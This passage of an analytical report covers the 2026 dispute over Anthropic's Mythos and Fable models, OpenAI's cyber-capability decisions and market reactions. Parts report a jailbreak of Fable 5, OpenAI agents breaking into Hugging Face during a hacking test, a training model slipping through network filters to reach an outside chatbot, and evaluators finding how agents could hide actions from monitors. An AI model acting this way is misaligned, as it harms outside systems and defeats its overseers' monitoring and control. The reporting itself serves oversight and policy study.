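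In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and forced it to turn off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Complying any other way would have required knowing each user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* raises this problem for all AI companies.

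The directive followed a reported *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. According to the Stimson Center, Amazon told senior White House officials about the jailbreak on June 12. If that date is right, the government acted within hours, leaving almost no time for an independent test.

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws. The company said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Outsiders couldn't judge this dispute well, because the government didn't explain its concern in its letter and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak sound harmless.

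Anthropic also said that testers, including American and British government staff, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That is a strong result, but it doesn't rule out a success rate that would matter for a model with so many users. For example, 3,000 hours of failed attempts would still be statistically consistent with one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, if 100,000 people each spent an hour trying, about 100 would succeed. Anthropic expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

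In April, governments were unsure what a withheld model could do, and Anthropic chose who used it. In June, most people involved accepted that the underlying model was capable, and the dispute was over whether its safeguards would hold once the public could use it. The directive therefore isn't an example of how governments respond to an unused and unverified capability, although Anthropic's warnings in April may have made it easier to justify. A company that has called a model too dangerous to release will find it harder to object when officials restrict a successor.

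The order also did little harm to the officials who issued it. Anthropic lost sales and its customers lost a tool, while the government could have been blamed if it had done nothing and an attack had followed. In the bargaining examples, a leader who doesn't suffer the losses from a fight will start one on weaker evidence, and the officials may have acted on weaker evidence for the same reason.

The US government restored access in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026) in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence. He withdrew the controls after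 Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

Some writers suspected that the White House was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. The Stimson Center says the dispute raised "understandable concerns" about this. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That suggests a wider worry about cyber capabilities, even though Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

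### What each side gained and conceded

By December, Anthropic and the government had settled some of their disagreements but not the original one.

| Issue | Before April 7 | By December 1 | Did Mythos change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's terms for using Claude | The Pentagon wanted all lawful uses and Anthropic refused two | Neither had given way, and the Pentagon had stopped using Claude | Apparently not |
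| Use by the rest of the US government | Uncertain because of the designation, though a court had blocked it for the time being | Vetted public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 | Probably, with help from the courts |
| Access for outside organisations | Anthropic decided | Anthropic vetted users, after a period in which Washington had blocked some of them | Yes, but Fable 5 and its jailbreak led to the strictest controls |
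| Government review before release | Little federal involvement | Voluntary screening of up to 30 days | Probably in part |

The US government gained an early look at new models and showed that it could shut one down in an afternoon. Anthropic got its models back on the market by adding safeguards, and it gained government customers. In July, Anthropic was still working with the government to broaden access to Mythos 5, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*, so the government kept some influence after it withdrew the licence requirement.

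On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under one of the two laws was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. It found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused to accept a contract term, not because of its public advocacy (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

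The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. But the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, though it hadn't done so, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also considered Claude's past refusals of requests from government users, which Anthropic had since resolved. None of this depended on Mythos, because Hegseth had made his decision five weeks before it was announced.

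The Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. If Mythos had given the company much leverage, it would probably have led to a compromise by then, or at least a delay. According to RUSI, OpenAI and Google were seeking agreements with the American security establishment, so the Pentagon had other suppliers. Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to rehear its challenge, which was still pending in mid-November.

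Other parts of the government moved the other way. On December 1, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made Mythos 5.2 available on Amazon's cloud service for the US government. Public-sector cybersecurity teams that passed Anthropic's checks could use it, including for some work covered by American arms-export rules. By then they had far more evidence than the April announcement. Some participants in the restricted release had reported a total of at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, although Anthropic hadn't said how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed.

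### Alarm, requests for access and deterrence

No government is known to have called off an attack or given in to a demand because of Mythos Preview. Compellence requires a demand, and neither Anthropic nor the White House publicly threatened to use the model against anyone. The foreign governments that responded most visibly were mostly American allies, and they wanted to use the model themselves. The Commerce Department did compel Anthropic in June, but it used export law.

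Washington could have threatened to withhold access, for example by telling the Commission that European agencies would get Mythos only if the EU relaxed its rules on American technology companies. Nobody has reported such an offer. A government trying to compel another normally makes its demands clear, but Bailey couldn't explain why British banks were still waiting for access in May.

The June directive showed allies that they could lose an American model overnight. RUSI thinks this will strengthen demands for "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign AI. It points to a new EU technology package and a British industry plan for a home-grown frontier model, though both must have been in preparation before June 12. In November the American congresswoman Lori Trahan said the United States should not have withheld Mythos from its closest intelligence partners, according to Head Topics'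 *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia and Five*. An Australian official with this worry is afraid of losing access to American AI rather than of an American attack.

Deterrence is most plausible for China and Russia, but their silence doesn't show that they were deterred. Anthropic has said that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available AI model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. Evidence that such groups cancelled operations after April would help, but one would also need to know why they cancelled them. A group might have feared retaliation with Mythos, or it might have found that the flaws it planned to use had been fixed, which would have stopped it even if it had never heard of the model.

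## How other developers, customers and markets reacted

OpenAI was already restricting access to its riskier cyber tools two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that asks users to prove their identity before using its models for risky security work. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI also invited security teams to apply for more capable or permissive models and offered defenders $10 million in credits. The restricted cyber model it released in April extended this programme, so the release is only weak evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

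### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic or race it?

By the day of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small set of companies, according to a source cited in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Claw Times reported that Axios later corrected a headline about these plans because OpenAI was preparing a separate cybersecurity product and wasn't staggering the release of a new model.

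On April 14, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that it had trained to refuse fewer security requests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Cyber Model to Limited Group in Race With Mythos* (2026) called this a race in its headline. But a week is probably too short to train and test such a model, so the announcement is more likely to have affected the release date than the decision to build it. OpenAI hasn't published an internal schedule from March that would show whether it moved the date.

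OpenAI rejected the strictest part of Anthropic's approach. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, whereas Anthropic had chosen a few dozen organisations. Axios drew the same contrast in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report cited by the AI-written news site Machine Herald (2026). Days later, on May 7, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of vetted security teams.

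OpenAI's model roughly matched Mythos, according to a source cited in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), although Mythos scored slightly higher on one major test. In April, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to catch up, but OpenAI needed only about one month.

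OpenAI could move that fast because it was already building the model. investingLive's *Anthropic's Mythos leak is about more than cybersecurity stocks* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had finished pre-training its next model, codenamed Spud, around the time the press learned of Mythos in late March. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. If Spud became GPT-5.5, as the timing suggests, OpenAI had done much of the work before it could react to Mythos. The Mythos announcement may still have led OpenAI to spend more on later models, but the speed of its response doesn't show that it did.

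Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach of selling a guarded model widely and limiting who could use a more permissive one. By June it was selling Fable 5 to anyone, with safeguards, and keeping the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted users. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, although Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before. Competition may have pushed Anthropic toward this approach.

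OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for dangerous capabilities, allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. On paper, then, a rival's claim about an unreleased model wouldn't be enough to justify lowering the requirements.

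Very little public evidence shows how Chinese developers responded. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, used the estimated seven-month Chinese lag to predict that adversaries could reach Mythos's level by November 2026 or sooner. This forecast extends an earlier trend, so a Chinese model that arrived on time wouldn't show that Mythos had prompted developers to work faster. A model that arrived in three months would be better evidence, though its developer might have started work on it before April. Chinese developers may also have reason to keep quiet about such a model, because the Chinese state collects newly found software flaws, reports some and keeps others for attacks.

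### When OpenAI couldn't rule out a danger

In August OpenAI had to decide what to do about its own unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, before it knew how dangerous the model was. Its framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks from them, without human help
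- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when somebody gives it only a goal.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI must start work on safeguards before making a formal finding. A model that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical needs extra protection during development.

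On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent. On September 1, after more tests, it declared Astra Critical.

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra without proof that the model was Critical, because it could not rule that out. This approach treats a model with a 40 percent chance of being Critical as dangerous, whereas waiting for proof would treat it as harmless. If OpenAI had waited, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker controls. Ruling out a danger is also hard, because OpenAI regards any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. Doubtful cases should become common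 as models get close to the threshold.

OpenAI had used the same reasoning in February, before the Mythos announcement. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but applied the safeguards for that level because it couldn't rule this out. The stakes were lower, because High capability doesn't require a halt in development.

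The rule is weak because OpenAI decides how much doubt is enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". "Cannot rule out" might mean a 5 percent chance or a 60 percent chance. OpenAI also continued some Astra training under the new controls. Once Astra was Critical, the framework allowed this only if OpenAI had already specified good enough safeguards, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had.

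#### The evidence and the limits on release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the September decision. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, one of the academic tests on which Mythos Preview had come first. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers during training, so it built a new test. This one used 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

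In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. In a separate test, it combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account complete control. This is only partial proof to outsiders, because OpenAI chose the tests and reported the results, but it is much more evidence than the company had in early August, when it slowed its own work.

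OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but to give its most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more defenders. In tests, the model refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters might have stopped some of the remaining 8.5 percent.

### Pauses that followed an attack

In July, a few weeks before OpenAI made its August decisions, its agents broke into Hugging Face while taking the ExploitGym hacking test. OpenAI says Astra wasn't among them. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then let the work resume in stages.

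OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, gave the attack and the early evidence about Astra as separate reasons for slowing down. The table shows how far each decision can be attributed to a capability that nobody had used for harm.

| OpenAI's decision in 2026 | What came before it | Can an unused capability explain it? |
|---|---|---|
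| Extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | Inconclusive tests | Yes |
| Stopping code and internet tools in research (July) | The Hugging Face attack | No |
| Two-week pause in some frontier training | The attack | Mostly not |
| Pausing Astra work that failed the new security requirements (August 7) | Tests of Astra, and the attack a few weeks earlier | Largely, though the attack influenced the requirements |
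| Holding back the largest training run until August 28 | Both | The two causes can't be separated |
| Pausing training of its most capable models (September 20 to October 1) | A model's unauthorised internet access | No |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model needed more time to meet standards that OpenAI had tightened after July | Only in part |

The two-week pause is the easiest to misread, because OpenAI announced it eleven days after its warning about Astra. OpenAI wrote in its September account that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and that the company used the time to make its training systems more secure. The pause covered some of Astra's training, but that doesn't mean Astra's abilities caused it.

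The precautions were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models used. For a research project that needs $10 million of computing a month, all of it under the new rules, monitoring would cost another $2 million a month, not counting delays. A developer that only wanted to advertise a powerful model could publish the warning and skip this expense, but outsiders couldn't easily tell that it had.

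The September incident was minor in itself. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes a model in training that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It used a gap in the network's filters to ask an outside chatbot, which didn't identify the person. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a human reviewer started looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI then paused training for 11 days. After July, it was evidently willing to stop for a breach that did little damage, though tests of an unused model had not led to such a broad pause.

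The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

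In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) again dated the company's stronger safeguards from the July attack. Dario Amodei's September call for developers to slow down also followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems. He may have wanted a slower pace anyway because of what he expected future models to do, but the timing makes his call poor evidence for the influence of an unused capability.

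### What customers changed

The organisations that changed most were those that could use the models. Mozilla's Firefox repairs, for example, depended on having Mythos Preview, so a bluff could not have produced them. OpenAI's tools had a similar effect without any alarm about a withheld model. OpenAI said its Codex Security product had helped fix more than 3,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by April 14.

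By November 2, maintainers elsewhere had fixed only about 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A specific finding can prompt people to act faster than a general warning. The maintainers of Brotli, a widely used data compression program, corrected an error in its code in February but did not release a new version, because nobody knew the error was dangerous. They released one after OpenAI showed that attackers could use the error to run their own code on other people's machines.

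Operators of power stations, water plants and factories were the furthest behind on updating their systems. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that IAPS cites, only 15 percent installed updates to their industrial systems at least once a month, and organisations in most sectors did so once a quarter or less. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and a similar share feared shutting down their equipment. The survey predates Mythos, but later surveys could be compared with it to measure any reaction.

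IAPS also cites figures in which the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and a confirmed attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. An operator that installs updates every 90 days waits an average of 45 days for the next round, so attackers who need 20 hours would have about 44 days to get in. If fear of Mythos led the operator to update monthly, attackers would still have about two weeks. The figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they exaggerate the danger from a typical flaw. Most of the fall came before Mythos, so an operator who sped up repairs in 2026 had other good reasons to do so.

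These operators may also have had less help. IAPS noted that the restricted release seemed to leave out the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell, although Anthropic hadn't published a full list of participants.

Banks asked for access, and eurozone banks also wrote plans because their supervisor demanded them. There are few figures for what banks or anyone else spent. Demand for security software rose after the Mythos announcement, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026). But shares in CrowdStrike, one of the largest sellers, fell 7 percent on June 4 because its sales forecasts disappointed investors. Customers may have been worried but still bought less than investors had hoped.

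### What share prices can and can't show

Share prices respond within minutes, so they might reveal whether investors believed the claims about Mythos. The usual way to find out is an *event study*. As *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains, a researcher estimates a company's normal return from a period before the news and compares it with the return in a short window around the news. A common version is

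abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ),

where R is the company's return in the window and Rₘ is the whole market's. The numbers α and β come from the earlier period and describe how the share usually moves with the market.

Suppose a security company has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and the market falls 1.5 percent on the day of the news. The share should fall 1.8 percent. If it falls 6 percent, the abnormal return is −4.2 percent, which the news might explain.

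Looking at more companies helps less than it seems to, because security shares tend to move together. Suppose each company's abnormal return typically varies by 2 percentage points a day. If 13 companies moved independently, their average would vary by about 0.55 points, and an average fall of 4.2 points would be nearly eight times that. If the correlation between each pair is instead 0.5, the average varies by about 1.5 points, and the same fall is less than three times the usual variation.

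Nobody appears to have published an event study of Mythos. The evidence is press accounts and one newsletter's tracker, which report raw price changes. The sharpest reaction came on March 27, the day after Fortune reported that a data leak had revealed the model's existence. The table gives the smallest and largest falls reported in Claw Times, RTTNews' *Cybersecurity Stocks Fall After Anthropic AI Security Report* (2026) and AllMind's *Cybersecurity stocks plunge as Anthropic’s ‘Claude Mythos’ leak sparks AI fear*.

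| Share or fund | Smallest reported fall | Largest reported fall |
|---|---|---|
| iShares cybersecurity fund | 3% | 4.5% |
| CrowdStrike | 6% | 7% |
| Zscaler | 4.5% | 6% |
| Okta | 3% | More than 7% |

The figures probably differ because reporters took them at different times of day. This makes a careful estimate difficult, but other news is a bigger problem. AllMind mentions geopolitical worries affecting the whole market. XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) partly attributes the sell-off to Claude Code Security, an Anthropic tool that helps programmers write safer software and could take business from security companies. An event study using that day couldn't separate fear of Mythos from fear of an ordinary competitor.

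XTB was sceptical of the sell-off. It pointed out that a company with an extraordinary security model had just suffered a data leak, and suggested that the model might be weaker than Anthropic claimed or that the leak might be deliberate. Investors seem to have reconsidered too. TradingPedia's *UBS flags cybersecurity pullback as entry point despite AI attack fears* (2026) reports that the fund had recovered its losses by April 3 and that the bank UBS was calling the fall a chance to buy.

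The official announcement on April 7 is even harder to study. Investors already knew the model existed, so a price change that day would reflect only the new information. Part of that information was that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose shares had fallen after the leak, would be among the first companies to use Mythos, so the announcement could have helped them and hurt a competitor without access.

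Security shares fell in April, but *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) reports that a group of 13 companies had gained 64.4 percent for the year by November 2. That ten-month gain can't be credited to one model, particularly because the period included the Hugging Face attack.

Security shares rose in mid-September, the reverse of their reaction in March. Baystreet.ca's *Why Cybersecurity Stocks Soared, AI Soured* reported that the rise came after OpenAI and Anthropic expressed concern about safety. Dangerous AI can hurt a security company by making its products obsolete, or help it by frightening customers into buying more. If investors expected the first effect to lower the share price by 5 percent and the second to raise it by 5 percent, the price wouldn't move, even if they fully believed that the AI was dangerous.
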